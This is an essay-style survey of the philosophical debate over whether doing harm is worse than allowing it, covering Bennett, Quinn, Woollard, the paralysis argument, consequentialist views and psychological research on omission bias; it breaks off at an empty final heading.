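Bennett explained the intuition that doing harm is worse than allowing it by how hard the harm usually is to avoid. In his view, we allow a harm when nearly everything we could have done would have led to it, so avoiding it usually takes some trouble, and we do harm when hardly anything else we could have done would have led to it, so avoiding it is usually easy. It is worse to be responsible for a harm we could easily have avoided, so doing harm is usually worse than allowing it. But if the two are equally hard to avoid and nothing else differs, Bennett thinks there is no moral difference between them.

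This explains many ordinary judgments, such as why we blame people more for pushing strangers into rivers than for failing to jump in after them. It doesn't explain the common judgment about Bob. He would die if he spared Victor in either case, yet most people think only pushing the boulder is wrong. Bennett would have to say that they are applying a habit formed in cases where the sacrifices differ.

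#### Staying still

Quinn discusses two cases in which Bennett's analysis seems to classify people's behaviour wrongly. In the first, Henry is in a room where dust is settling on a tiny electric circuit. If he stays still, the dust will close the circuit and set off an explosion that kills Bill. Any movement will prevent this. Staying still is only one of the many ways Henry could behave, so on Bennett's analysis he does harm by doing so, though most people would say that he lets Bill die.

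In the second case, the room contains a motion detector, and any movement will set off the explosion. Nearly everything Henry could do leads to Bill's death, so on Bennett's analysis, if Henry waves an arm, he merely allows the death. Most people would say that he kills Bill. It would also seem to them permissible for Henry to save five other people by staying still in the first room, but not by moving in the second.

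Bennett replied that people can do harm by staying still. If a man finds himself sitting on a woman's chest and stays there until she suffocates, we would hardly say that he merely let her die. Bennett thought we misjudge the case of the room with the dust because staying still so rarely makes a difference. He suggested that if Henry had to sweat and strain against muscle spasms to keep still while the dust settled, we would be more willing to say that Henry did harm.

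The chest case shows that a person can sometimes do harm by staying still. But the man's body is pressing the air out of the woman's lungs, whereas Henry's body does nothing to Bill. Bennett's reply also seems less convincing for the second room, because he would have to say that only habit makes us think of waving an arm and setting off a bomb as killing.

#### Two assassins

Howard-Snyder's best-known counterexample is an assassin called Sassan, who is about to shoot his target. A second assassin, Baxter, is watching and will shoot the target if Sassan hesitates. Sassan could shoot Baxter instead, but he shoots the target. Most of the ways Sassan could have behaved would have led to the target's death, so Bennett's analysis implies that he merely allowed it, even though he aimed the gun and pulled the trigger.

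Bennett answered that the harm to explain is the target's death by a particular time, and that Baxter would have killed him slightly later. Howard-Snyder replied that we can easily change the story so that the target would have died at exactly the same moment, for example by having Baxter stand closer or use a faster gun.

According to *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, the mistake is to assume that people who do or allow a harm must make the difference to whether it happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a repair by Woollard that avoids this assumption by asking how many of the agent's possible movements would have left the relevant fact about the agent's behaviour true. In Sassan's case, the relevant fact is that he pulled the trigger. Hardly any of his other possible movements would have left that true, so he did the harm.

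The repair does not solve the dust case, because staying still remains only one of the many ways Henry could have behaved. And if Bennett's analysis does not match the distinction people draw, the fact that his distinction lacks moral significance is weak evidence that theirs lacks it too. The doctrine's defenders still have to say what the distinction is and why it matters.

### Whose body it is

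Quinn's defence of the doctrine starts from one of Foot's cases. You are driving a jeep to the beach to rescue five people from the rising tide. The only quick route is a narrow path, and someone on it cannot get out of your way in time. Most people think you must not drive over that person, even to save the five.

Quinn asks who decides what happens to the body of the person on the path. If killing needs no more justification than letting die, other people may destroy the body whenever they stand to gain more than its owner would lose. The owner would be safe only when the balance of costs happened to be favourable, and refusing would give no protection. Quinn concludes that the body would really belong to the human community, which could use it however was best overall. For something to belong to a person, he thinks, that person's say over it must be able to outweigh the greater needs of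 others.

He infers that negative rights, which protect people from interference, must be stronger than positive rights, which entitle them to help. These rights depend on what their holder wants, so a surgeon may cut open a patient who consents. Since doing harm violates a negative right and allowing harm violates at most a positive one, doing harm is harder to justify.

Howard-Snyder objected in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* (2002) that Quinn's defence of negative rights is strange because it does not identify anything special about them. She thinks his reasoning would support letting rights over the upper half of the body take precedence over rights over the lower half just as well, since that arbitrary rule would also give people authority over something.

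#### Imposing on other people

Woollard agrees that Quinn's argument is incomplete and tries to supply the missing part. She borrows an observation from Kamm about two drivers. A driver who hits a pedestrian intrudes on something that belongs to him, his body. If morality required a driver to swerve into a tree to save a pedestrian from some other danger, his needs would intrude on what belongs to her, because she would have to put her body and car at his service. Woollard calls the first kind of intrusion causal imposition and the second normative imposition.

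On her account, a person does harm if their behaviour is part of the sequence of facts that leads to it. When Bob pushes the boulder, it rolls and hits Victor. His push is part of that sequence, so he does the harm. When he drives on instead of blocking the boulder, the absence of his car is only a background condition, like the absence of a wall. He therefore allows the harm, and directly affects only what belongs to him.

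Woollard argues that something belongs to a person only if other people normally leave it alone and cannot demand its use whenever they could do more good with it. People therefore need protection from both interference and such demands. A constraint against doing harm protects Victor from the boulder, and a permission to allow harm protects Bob from having to give up his life to stop it. This answers Howard-Snyder, because a rule that distinguished the upper half of the body from the lower would not protect anyone from either interference or demands.

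The protection is not absolute. We may speak to people even though our voices make their eardrums vibrate, and someone might have to drive a stranger with a heart attack to hospital even if it damaged the car. But Woollard thinks the protection has to hold in some emergencies, because authority that ended whenever something important was at stake would not be real authority.

A consequentialist can ask why people's bodies should belong to them in this demanding sense. Woollard answers that otherwise nothing would truly belong to anyone, which she finds highly implausible. Consequentialists can agree that people's control over their own bodies is valuable, and count its loss as part of a bad outcome. But they would then have to violate one person's control to prevent two similar violations, and Quinn and Woollard would regard this as another way of treating the body as common property. The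 two sides ultimately disagree about whether to bring about people's authority over their bodies as widely as possible or to respect it in each case.

Defenders of the distinction also have to explain when it is permissible to harm one person to save others. In Judith Jarvis Thomson's version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Many people think the bystander may turn it, though this means killing one person instead of letting five die. Derek Parfit took this to show that it does not matter whom a threat is heading towards. Kamm replied with a case with five people on each track. If doing harm were no harder to justify than allowing it, the bystander could decide by tossing a coin, but clearly they should leave the trolley alone.

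Kamm's case is good evidence that the distinction matters even with trolleys. It does not explain why saving five lives justifies turning a trolley but not driving a jeep over someone. Thomson decided in 2008 that the bystander may not turn the trolley after all, so some defenders of the distinction would deny that there is anything to explain.

### The paralysis argument

MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, try to show that the doctrine has an absurd consequence once we consider the distant future. They start with a drive to the supermarket. The driver slightly delays other people on the road, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A delay of a few milliseconds can change which of about 200 million sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child may be born. That child will grow up, drive, delay other people and perhaps have children too.

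A typical American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three accidents in a thousand are fatal. If a single trip to buy milk changes who is born, it may therefore cause a great many deaths over the centuries and prevent a great many others. MacAskill and Mogensen admit that some trips will not change who is born, but their argument requires only a significant chance that a trip will.

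Their argument then runs as follows:

1. Almost any act will have many distant effects that nobody can foresee, some harmful and some beneficial.
2. If we act, we do the distant harms that follow. If we stay at home and sit still, we only allow them.
3. We have no more reason to expect distant harms, or distant benefits, from acting than from sitting still.
4. The reason against doing a harm is stronger than the reason against allowing an equal harm.
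5. Benefits do not make up for this. The reason against doing a harm is stronger than the reason for producing an equal benefit, and the reason for producing a benefit is no stronger than the reason for allowing one.
6. The distant effects of an act matter far more in total than its foreseeable effects.
7. So we should do as little as possible.

The fifth premise has two parts. The first is that doing harm weighs more than doing good. In Foot's jeep case, driving over the person on the path would also save five people, so anyone who forbids it must think this. The second part is that the benefits we produce don't carry the same extra weight as the harms we do. Suppose you have a vial of medicine and could use it to save one person, or let someone else use it to save five. Obviously you should let the other person save the five. If the benefits we produce did carry that extra weight, you might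 have to save the one person yourself.

Invented figures show how the premises combine. Suppose driving and sitting still can each be expected to lead to 1,000 distant deaths and 1,000 lives saved. Let a death we cause count as −2, a death we allow as −1, and a life saved as 1 either way. Driving then scores −2,000 + 1,000 = −1,000, and sitting still scores −1,000 + 1,000 = 0. Buying the milk would have to be worth as much as saving 1,000 lives to justify the trip. An act-consequentialist counts every death as −1, so both options score 0 and the benefit of having the milk is enough to justify driving. James Lenman has argued that consequentialists face a problem too, since they have no idea what their acts are worth, but that problem doesn't require them to sit still.

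MacAskill and Mogensen think it is absurd to conclude that we should sit still. They think defenders of the doctrine must give up one of the premises or some other part of their view.

#### Which premise to reject

Lenman suggested that people should normally ignore effects they cannot foresee. This is sensible for an effect that is unlikely and small. But suppose a button you are about to press has a tiny chance of killing one person, and you learn that it has the same chance of killing a million. MacAskill and Mogensen think you clearly have to reconsider, so no fixed probability is low enough to ignore. Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, adds that distant harms are foreseeable in one important sense, because we know there will be some even though we don't know who will suffer them. Similarly, someone who knows only that a chemical will one day turn poisonous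 has a strong reason not to tip it into a well.

Another possibility is that we do not *do* a harm that results from other people's free choices. MacAskill and Mogensen answer with the example of an arms trader who can sell weapons to a brutal dictatorship. If the trader refuses, a less scrupulous competitor will make the sale. Most people think the trader should refuse, even though the dictatorship's soldiers would do the killing.

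The second premise is the least secure. On Bennett's analysis, sitting still can be a way of doing harm, and most other things we could do would not have led to the exact future that follows from sitting still. We would then be doing harm whatever we chose, even if we stayed at home. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that most people reject Bennett's verdict on Henry and the dust. They also argue that even if the whole future depends on our sitting still, each separate event in it may not. They are somewhat uncertain about this premise, but suspect that any replacement for sitting still, such as living without plans or intentions, would be almost as bad.

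Their own solution concerns the sixth premise. Some acts aim to improve the distant future, for example by reducing the risk of human extinction. The reasons for these acts may be as weighty as the reasons against doing distant harms, so the acts can be permissible. But this does not justify ordinary acts, such as a trip to buy milk, unless they also benefit future people. Anyone who accepts this solution therefore has little basis for objecting that consequentialism is too demanding.

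### Risk before the act

Unruh offers a less demanding way out by limiting the fourth premise. Unruh's later article, *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, explores the view that when behaviour does not increase anyone's risk of suffering harm, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. Risk here means the risk people face before the act, when nobody knows who will be harmed.

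Unruh compares three cases involving a motorway bridge. In the first, Ann places a rock on the rail, where it is very likely to fall onto the road. In the second, she leaves a rock that is already there, though she could remove it. In the third, she replaces the rock with an identical one that is just as likely to fall, but probably at a different moment. If the new rock hits a car, Ann has harmed a driver whom the old one might have missed. But replacing the rock did not increase any driver's risk, and Unruh thinks it is much easier to justify than placing the rock in the first case.

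The trip to the supermarket is more like replacing the rock, because for any particular person who will be alive in 200 years, the trip is as likely to prevent an early death as to cause one. If each death the driver causes therefore counts as −1 instead of −2, driving and sitting still both score 0, and the driver's wish for milk is enough to justify the trip.

#### The ambulance

MacAskill and Mogensen had already answered a similar reply with a case of Kamm's. A community is considering buying an ambulance whose on-board AI will not let it stop for a pedestrian if it must keep going to save a larger number of people inside. Everyone in the community would be more likely to survive with the ambulance than without it. Yet most people think it would be wrong to buy it. So an act can apparently violate the constraint against doing harm even if it improves everyone's prospects.

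Unruh replies that we should consider each kind of harm separately, not people's overall prospects. A company that sells a product which raises the risk of one cancer and lowers the risk of another must still justify raising the first risk. The ambulance makes people more likely to be run over, but compensates for this by improving their chance of treatment. The trip to the supermarket does not increase anyone's distant risk of any kind of harm.

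This answer works only if we have a principled way of sorting harms into kinds. If the relevant kind is "dying on the road", the ambulance may well lower everyone's risk. If it is "dying in an accident that would not have happened without this trip", even a trip to buy milk raises the risk. Unruh's classification is natural, since being run over is different from going without treatment, but the answer needs a general rule that excludes the other two classifications.

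A case about vaccines supports the reply more directly. An officer in charge of a mass vaccination can take vials from either of two stores. The same share of vials in each is contaminated and will cause the disease. The officer chooses the second store because it involves less paperwork. This changes who will fall ill without raising anyone's risk before the vials go out. The choice seems permissible, even though the officer knows it will make some people ill who would otherwise have stayed well. Unruh accepts that these people may be entitled to compensation. Compensation depends on what happened, but whether the choice was permissible depends on the risks at the time.

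#### The assassin and the arms trader

The case of the two assassins is harder for Unruh to explain. If Baxter is certain to shoot, Sassan does not increase the target's risk of death by shooting first, so the reason against shooting should be much weaker than usual. Unruh suggests that we find this hard to accept because in real life nobody could be certain that Baxter would have fired. That may be part of the explanation, but the shooting still seems clearly wrong when we stipulate that Baxter would not have missed, perhaps because Sassan intends to kill.

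The arms trader need not intend anyone's death. If a competitor is certain to sell the dictator the same weapons, the trader adds nothing to the risk that any civilian faces. The sale also leaves no one worse off than they would otherwise have been, whereas the driver's trip will leave some people worse off. A principle that excuses the driver should therefore be at least as lenient towards the trader. Unruh's principle can stop the paralysis argument, but anyone who accepts the principle and still thinks the trader should refuse needs another reason, perhaps that it is wrong to take part in someone else's crimes.

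## Consequentialist reasons to judge some omissions less harshly

Act-consequentialists can judge many omissions less harshly than acts without giving the distinction between doing and allowing harm any weight of its own. They count a death the same whether someone causes it or fails to prevent it, which seems to commit them to treating a person who ignores a famine appeal like a poisoner. But Bennett's point that it usually takes more trouble to prevent a harm than to avoid doing one gives them a reason to be more lenient about many omissions, and the classic utilitarians had other reasons.

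### Bentham and Mill on doing nothing

In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Bentham classed omissions as acts. Striking someone is a positive act, and not striking them on a particular occasion is a negative one. He warned that the wording used to describe an act does not show which kind it is. "To starve" someone sounds like a positive act, but it can mean not bringing them food. In a footnote, he added that keeping quiet about a conspiracy may be as much an act of will as joining it. He also thought the state must punish people who do not pay a tax, even if paying it never crossed their minds.

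In a later chapter, *Of the Limits of the Penal Branch of Jurisprudence*, Bentham wrote that each person ought to perform every act that promises to benefit the community on the whole. This is close to claim C, that omitting an act is wrong if the act is better than its omission. But he denied that the law should compel every such act. Punishment is an evil, and it can do more harm than the offence. Lawmakers have to threaten harsher penalties when offenders are hard to catch. Some misconduct, such as ingratitude, is so hard to define that punishing it would endanger innocent people. And a kindness is often valuable partly because it is voluntary.

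Mill took a similar view in *On Liberty* (1859). He wrote that a person can cause evil by inaction as well as by action, and is justly accountable in both cases. But he thought society should be much more cautious about using compulsion against inaction, normally holding people answerable for doing evil and only exceptionally for not preventing it. His exceptions included giving evidence in court and saving someone's life. In other cases, he thought, people may behave better if left to their own discretion, or the attempt to control them may do more harm than it prevents.

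Mill wrote that when society has good reason not to enforce a duty, people should judge themselves "all the more rigidly" for neglecting it, because nobody else will call them to account.

### Wrong but not worth punishing

Bentham and Mill both distinguished whether an omission is wrong from what other people should do about it. Act-consequentialists judge blame by its results. Pogge (2008) notes that they may therefore have reason to blame and punish omissions less than acts, because blame and punishment are less effective against omissions.

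Suppose a man freezes to death on a station bench after 300 passengers have walked past him. Any one of them could have saved him by calling an ambulance, so an act-consequentialist has to say that each of them did wrong. But the police would struggle to find out who noticed him, who thought he was asleep and who assumed that someone else had called. Three hundred trials would be expensive, and might mainly teach people to avoid looking at strangers who may need help. If someone had pushed the man under a train, the police would be looking for one culprit, and a conviction would probably deter others.

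This explains why a consequentialist might treat omissions leniently, but not why most people think many omissions are less *wrong*. It also doesn't resolve the case of the mountain rescuer who can reach the hospital only by pushing a boulder onto Charlie. An act-consequentialist still has to say that she should push it, whether or not blaming her for refusing would do any good.

The reason also fails when an omission is as easy to prove and deter as an act. If the station guard was the only person who saw the man, knew he was freezing and had a telephone in his hand, blaming the guard is likely to do as much good as blaming someone for a minor assault, and probably more. Bentham accepted this and asked why the law should not require everyone to save a person in danger when they can do it without harming themselves.

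### What people can be expected to notice

Nobody can consider everything that might follow from what they do. Woollard (2010), in *Doing/Allowing and the Deliberative Requirement*, compares the attempt to listing every common English word whose fourth letter is "w". You know all the words and can check any one of them, but there are too many to search. If morality required a search like that before every act, we would never act.

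Woollard concludes that, of the harms we could foresee, we have a duty to look out only for those that a person of normal abilities would notice when thinking with reasonable care and wanting not to hurt anyone. She argues that these include most of the harms we would do, but not most of the harms we would allow.

She compares two runners on a cliff path. The first will knock into a parked vehicle with its brake off and send it over the edge. The second will run past a vehicle that is already rolling, which he could stop with a rock. The first vehicle will go over only if the runner takes the path, whereas the second will go over if the runner takes the path or does almost anything else.

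Woollard thinks we naturally notice the first kind of effect when we consider a plan. Someone deciding whether to drive to work will think of the petrol, because driving would use it. The vehicle on the path is like the petrol, so the first runner has probably been careless if he does not think of it. The second runner could easily fail to think of the rolling vehicle without being careless.

Woollard offers this as an indirect defence of the distinction between doing and allowing harm, but consequentialists can use it too. Attention is limited, so people will probably prevent more harm by checking what their own plans would change than by trying to survey every danger in the world. But the argument depends on a claim about how people think, which Woollard says an experimental psychologist might be able to prove but a philosopher could not.

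She also limits her conclusion in three ways. It covers only harms that are side effects of a legitimate aim, so it does not excuse Rachels's Jones, who lets his cousin drown to get the inheritance. It does not show that doing harm is worse in itself than allowing it. And it gives only a default, which changes when the danger is obvious. If a child is lying bleeding beside the path, the second runner cannot excuse himself by saying that he had too much else to think about.

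### Rules that people can teach and follow

Rule-consequentialists go further and can say that some omissions with terrible outcomes are not wrong. Pogge explains that they apply the consequentialist test to rules and judge conduct by the rules that pass. On this view, we should follow the rules that would make the world go best if we followed them, even when breaking one would do more good. Brad Hooker, a leading recent defender, asks which rules would have the best expected results if nearly everyone in each new generation accepted them, counting the burdens of getting people to accept them.

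"Do not kill" does very well on this test. A small child can understand it, and most people give up almost nothing by obeying it. They can obey it towards everyone at once, even while asleep. When someone breaks it, the police usually know what to look for. "Prevent every death you can" does badly because parents would have to teach their children to give up almost every other aim, and few parents would succeed. People who tried to follow it would also often get in each other's way. A beach, for example, is safer when one lifeguard is assigned to watch the water than when everyone tries to do it.

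A strict rule against killing also protects people from other people's mistakes. Suppose we allowed anyone to kill one person whenever they believed it would save five. If p is the chance that such a belief is correct, each killing saves 5p lives on average and ends one. Allowing this would do more harm than good if p is below 0.2, and people who have talked themselves into killing may well be wrong more than four times in five.

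On this view, the mountain rescuer should leave the boulder alone even though pushing it would save one more life. Claim B, that a right act is better than its omission, is then false of individual acts, and so is claim C. The usual objection is that someone who cares about outcomes has no reason to follow a rule when they know that breaking it would be better. Act-consequentialists would keep the rule as a good habit and admit that it sometimes leads people to do wrong. Rule-consequentialists can answer that few people ever know that breaking the rule would be better, but that only makes exceptions rare. It does not explain why the rescuer must follow the rule when she does know.

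The rule-consequentialist case for leniency also does not extend to easy rescues. The rule "If you alone can save someone's life with little sacrifice, do it" is nearly as easy to teach and follow as "do not kill", and it would save many lives, so any plausible set of best rules will include something like it. Hooker also includes a duty to prevent disasters, which can override other rules.

### Counting the killing itself

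Some consequentialists try to explain why killing is worse than letting die by changing what they count as part of the outcome. Muñoz (2020), in *The Rejection of Consequentializing*, discusses this strategy using a well-known case. A runaway trolley is heading for five workers, and you can stop it only by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path. One death is better than five, but most people think you must not push him. A consequentialist can agree by counting the killing itself as bad, in addition to the death it causes.

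Suppose each death counts as −1 and each killing as a further −5. Pushing the man to save the five workers then scores −6, and standing still scores −5. But if a villain started the trolley in order to murder the workers, standing still leads to five killings and scores −30, which implies that you should push. To avoid this conclusion, consequentialists can rank outcomes from each person's own standpoint and give extra weight only to that person's own killings. If *you* started the trolley earlier, the five deaths would also be your killings, so consequentialists must give extra weight only to a killing you would commit now.

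| Who started the trolley | Push | Stand still, if every killing counts extra | Stand still, if only your own killings count extra | Stand still, if only a killing you commit now counts extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | −6 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| A villain | −6 | −30 | −5 | −5 |
| You, earlier | −6 | −30 | −30 | −5 |

The last column matches the common verdict in every case. But Muñoz argues that people who take this route give up their reason for being consequentialists. He thinks the idea that it can never be wrong to bring about the best outcome is attractive only if acting is nothing more than producing outcomes. He finds it much less attractive to say that it can never be wrong to hold the belief that has the best outcome, though he allows that some people may accept this. If a despot offers you a fortune to believe that 2 + 2 = 5, the money may be a reason to get yourself hypnotised,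 but it isn't evidence that 2 + 2 = 5.

Muñoz then imagines a supervillain who can make people disappear by willing it. In one case, five people are about to disappear, and he saves them by making a sixth disappear. In the other, all six are about to disappear, he can save either the five or the sixth, and he saves the five. Both acts have the same effects, since five people survive and one disappears. Anyone who thinks the first act is worse must be responding to something other than its effects, such as the fact that the sixth person was in no danger until the villain chose him. But if facts like that can count against an act, so can rights and promises, and it is no longer obvious that the best outcome always settles what we may do.

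In *New Consequentialism and the New Doing-Allowing Distinction*, Hurley (2018) makes a related objection to the view that all reasons are reasons to bring something about. I can bring it about that Sue goes to a meeting by paying her or calling in a favour. But when I go myself, I simply have reasons to go and don't usually treat my going as a result to arrange.

Muñoz allows that there may be some other argument for counting killings this way, and his objection matters little to a philosopher who only wants to set out rival theories in a common format. But the strategy cannot help someone who wants to give the distinction no weight of its own, because the extra −5 is such a weight. It also makes killing worse without making letting die any better, so a man who lets a child drown in a shallow pond to keep his shoes dry still chooses −1 over roughly 0.

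### Whether governments can use the distinction

Sunstein and Vermeule (2005), in *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?*, argued that governments cannot excuse themselves by appealing to the distinction between acts and omissions, even if individuals can. They started from an estimate, based on 3,054 American counties, that each execution prevented eighteen murders on average. Other researchers disputed such findings. Richard Berk re-examined data from a similar study and found much weaker evidence of deterrence when he left out Texas. Sunstein and Vermeule asked readers to assume a large deterrent effect for the sake of argument.

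They imagine officials choosing between two packages of policies. Package A includes prison sentences and programmes to stop released prisoners reoffending. Package B adds the death penalty to these. If B leads to fewer deaths, they argue, officials who choose A have chosen a policy that will predictably lead to more murders, rather than merely omitted something. A government always has some policy in place, and its policies always permit or forbid something. When a court rejects a homeowner's complaint about a factory's smoke, for instance, it gives the factory a right to pollute.

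Sunstein and Vermeule think critics of the death penalty overlook the victims of these extra murders because nobody can name them in advance. They add that even people who count rights violations as bad outcomes should favour B, since murders violate rights too. And most philosophers who believe in strict duties not to kill allow exceptions when enough lives are at stake. Sunstein and Vermeule suggest that an execution that saves eighteen people may well qualify as an exception.

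#### Acting without doing harm

Hosein, in *Doing, Allowing, and the State*, replies that this argument concerns the wrong distinction. Suppose your car has mounted the pavement and is heading for a pedestrian. You have to turn the wheel to avoid killing him, but killing him would still be something you did. Similarly, a state must pay for courts and inspectors to avoid imprisoning innocent people, but when it imprisons one, it does the harm itself. Packages A and B both involve plenty of government activity, but the state kills people only under B.

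Hosein accepts that governments have special duties to protect their citizens, but adds that they also have special duties not to harm them. The balance between the two duties may therefore be the same for a government as for anyone else. For example, a police officer driving to save five people from drowning is not allowed to run someone over on the way, and neither is anyone else.

In *Deontology, Political Morality, and the State*, Lee agrees that Sunstein and Vermeule attack the wrong distinction, and also thinks their argument proves too much. After Congress repealed federal speed limits in 1995, many states raised theirs, and one study attributed 12,545 deaths over the next ten years to the repeal. If a government kills everyone whom a different policy would have saved, then the government killed those people, and morality might require an absurdly low speed limit.

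Even so, Lee doubts that the distinction between doing and allowing harm is enough to clear the state of blame. He imagines a prisoner, Sophie, whose guard will free five children if she shoots another prisoner, Bruno. If the children are strangers, perhaps she must refuse. That is harder to say if they are her own, and harder still if Bruno murdered her husband and escaped punishment. Governments resemble Sophie in the harder cases because they owe their citizens protection. Lee answers that they must also respect limits on their power, such as the rule that the state may not punish people more than they deserve. These duties can conflict, but that does not mean the duty to protect always takes priority. *Killing in Good Conscience* warns that Sunstein and Vermeule's reasoning would justify other injustices by the state as well as executions.

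#### What consequentialists should expect of governments

Act-consequentialists don't need the argument about packages, since they already compare the outcomes of all available policies. They can also accept the example of speed limits. Road deaths count fully, but so does the time millions of drivers save, and the best limit depends on both.

Some of their reasons for leniency are much weaker for a government than for a passer-by. A runner cannot look out for every danger, but a government can employ people whose main job is to do so. A health ministry that overlooks thousands of preventable deaths therefore can't use distraction as an excuse. The argument from rules may still apply to governments, because officials make mistakes and sometimes abuse their powers. A rule that the state must never execute anyone might have better results than a rule that lets officials do it whenever they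 think it will save lives. Judging this requires evidence about how governments behave, including whether executions deter murder at all.

No such rule would protect a government that failed to enforce its own laws. Sunstein and Vermeule imagine a state that does not punish people who murder African Americans. Its officials know about the killings, have the police and courts to deal with them, and alone have the authority to do so. They are in the same position as the station guard with the telephone in his hand.

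## Testing a judgment for bias towards inaction

Someone with good reasons to judge some omissions leniently may still prefer inaction where those reasons don't apply. Psychologists call this omission bias, the tendency to judge a harmful act more harshly than an equally harmful omission, or to prefer inaction whatever the outcome.

### Vaccines and salad dressing

In *Reluctance to vaccinate*, Ritov and Baron (1990) asked people to imagine having a one-year-old child during a series of flu epidemics. Without a vaccine, 10 children in 10,000 would die of the flu. The vaccine would prevent the flu completely but could have fatal side effects. The participants marked the highest death rate among vaccinated children at which they would still vaccinate their own child. Anyone who cared only about the child's chance of survival would accept any rate below 10 in 10,000. In one experiment with 20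 participants, the average limit was about 5.5 in 10,000. When Ritov and Baron asked about a law requiring vaccination, the average limit was about 5.8.

In another version, the vaccine had no side effects but sometimes failed to prevent the flu, and the average limit for the participants' own child rose to 7.1. A vaccinated child is in equal danger in both versions at any given death rate, but the participants tolerated more deaths from flu that the vaccine failed to prevent than from the vaccine's side effects.

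Ritov and Baron also told participants that only 100 children in 10,000 were vulnerable to the side effects, and that no test could show which ones. This gives parents no reason to change their estimate of their own child's risk, but the average limit fell to 4.35. It fell to 3.2 when Ritov and Baron added that the vulnerable children had a high level of a certain chemical in their bodies. Ritov and Baron's explanation is that people who notice missing information want it before they act, and hold back even when they cannot get it.

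In *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) asked students to judge wrongdoers in short stories. In one story, John, a club tennis player, is about to play the professional Ivan Lendl in a final. At dinner the night before, John remembers that Lendl is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the house salad dressing contains it. In some endings John recommends the dressing, and in others Lendl orders it himself and John keeps quiet, hoping that a stomach ache will ruin Lendl's sleep. Of 57 students, 37 (65%) rated John's silence as less immoral than his recommendation, and only one rated an omission as worse. In another story, a witness to a car accident either lies to the police to protect the guilty driver or tells them nothing, and 39 students (68%) judged the silence less harshly than the lie.

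Perhaps the students thought a man who recommends the dressing is more determined to do harm than one who stays silent. To test this, Spranca and colleagues wrote a version in which John is just about to recommend the dressing when Lendl orders it. Of 36 participants, 33 agreed that John's intention was the same whether he spoke or not. Ten of those 33 still judged the recommendation worse, and none judged the silence worse. Beliefs about intention may therefore explain part of the original result, but they don't explain all of it.

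A further experiment had no wrongdoer. The 48 participants imagined a patient with an infection that had a 20% chance of causing permanent brain damage. A procedure would remove that danger but had a 15% chance of causing brain damage itself. They then considered the same choice with the two percentages reversed. They rated each option from −100 to 100, and these are the average ratings when they imagined being the patient's doctor:

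| Risk of brain damage | Treat | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 53.4 | 62.9 |
| 20% | −51.5 | −38.0 |

The participants cared much more about the risk than about whether the doctor acted, but they rated doing nothing higher than treating at both levels of risk. This preference sometimes outweighed the difference in risk. Across the doctor's choice and two similar ones, participants favoured doing nothing in 13% of comparisons where treatment was safer, but favoured treatment in only 2% of comparisons where doing nothing was safer.

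### Later studies

Connolly and Reb challenged the evidence from vaccination in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions* (2003). *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* (Jamison, Yay and Feldman, 2020) summarises the main criticisms. Vaccination is a complicated moral problem, and people may find it hard to weigh one small probability against another. Critics also suspected that the effect might disappear if each person saw only one version of a story.

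Jamison and colleagues therefore repeated the tennis and witness experiments with 313 Americans, each of whom read only one ending of each story. They registered their plan in advance, so they could not choose their analysis to suit the results. Participants again judged the harmful acts more immoral than the omissions, with effect sizes of d = 0.45 for the tennis player and 0.47 for the witness. Here d is the difference between the average ratings divided by their standard deviation. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the harmful act would judge it more harshly than a randomly chosen reader of the omission would judge the omission a little over 60% of the time.

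Participants also thought that the people who acted intended harm more strongly (d = 0.28 and 0.58), which would be a legitimate reason to judge them more harshly. The earlier version, in which John is about to speak, deals with this problem, but its participants could compare both endings. The effect appears in both designs, so neither weakness is likely to explain all of it.

*Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains* (DeScioli, Asao and Kurzban, 2012) found similar differences for a wide range of offences. For injuring someone, the average wrongness rating was 20.0 for an act and 11.8 for an omission. The difference was smaller for littering, and too small to be reliable for using marijuana.

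A meta-analysis by Feldman's group, *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), combined 49 results from 13 articles. The average effect was 0.45, on a scale almost identical to d, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. The effect was stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions. There were some signs that studies were more likely to be published if they found an effect, but the effect remained after most corrections for this. Omission bias is therefore probably real and of moderate size, though the wide interval makes its exact size very uncertain.

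### Swapping the default

If you think it best to leave something alone, you may prefer either the outcome of inaction or inaction itself. You can find out which by changing the case so that inaction brings the other outcome, and judging it again.

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an easy example to try. You owe a close relative an old debt that you have promised to repay. Your relative is now very successful, while you are struggling. If you repay the money, you keep your promise but strain your finances. If you don't, you have money for your own needs but break your promise and damage your relative's trust.

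- **Nothing arranged:** You have not started the repayment. Will you start it?
- **Transfer scheduled:** You have scheduled a bank transfer, which will go through tomorrow morning unless you cancel it. Will you cancel it?

There are four possible pairs of answers:

| Start the repayment? | Cancel the transfer? | What happens to the debt | What the answers favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | You repay it in both versions | Keeping the promise |
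| No | Yes | You don't repay it in either version | Keeping the money |
| No | No | You repay it only if you had scheduled a transfer | Inaction |
| Yes | Yes | You repay it only if you had not scheduled a transfer | Action |

Suppose you promised to repay some money. You wouldn't start the transfer yourself, but you also wouldn't cancel it if it were already scheduled. Needing the money doesn't explain both choices, because you need it just as much when the transfer is scheduled. Your promise doesn't explain both either, because you had already made it when nothing was arranged. Unless you can point to some other difference between the two cases, you seem to be favouring inaction for its own sake.

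Another difference arises if you told your relative to expect the money tomorrow, because cancelling the transfer will then cause a new disappointment. A fair test has to remove such differences or include them in both versions. Lee and colleagues avoided one of them. In the cases where another person will act unless the agent stops them, that person is never the agent's boss or commander, because an agent who doesn't intervene might simply be deferring to authority.

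It also helps to reword the question without changing the case. "Will you cancel the transfer?" can become "Will you let the transfer go through?" Anyone who answers "no" to both has contradicted themselves, since the transfer must either go through or not.

### The reversal test

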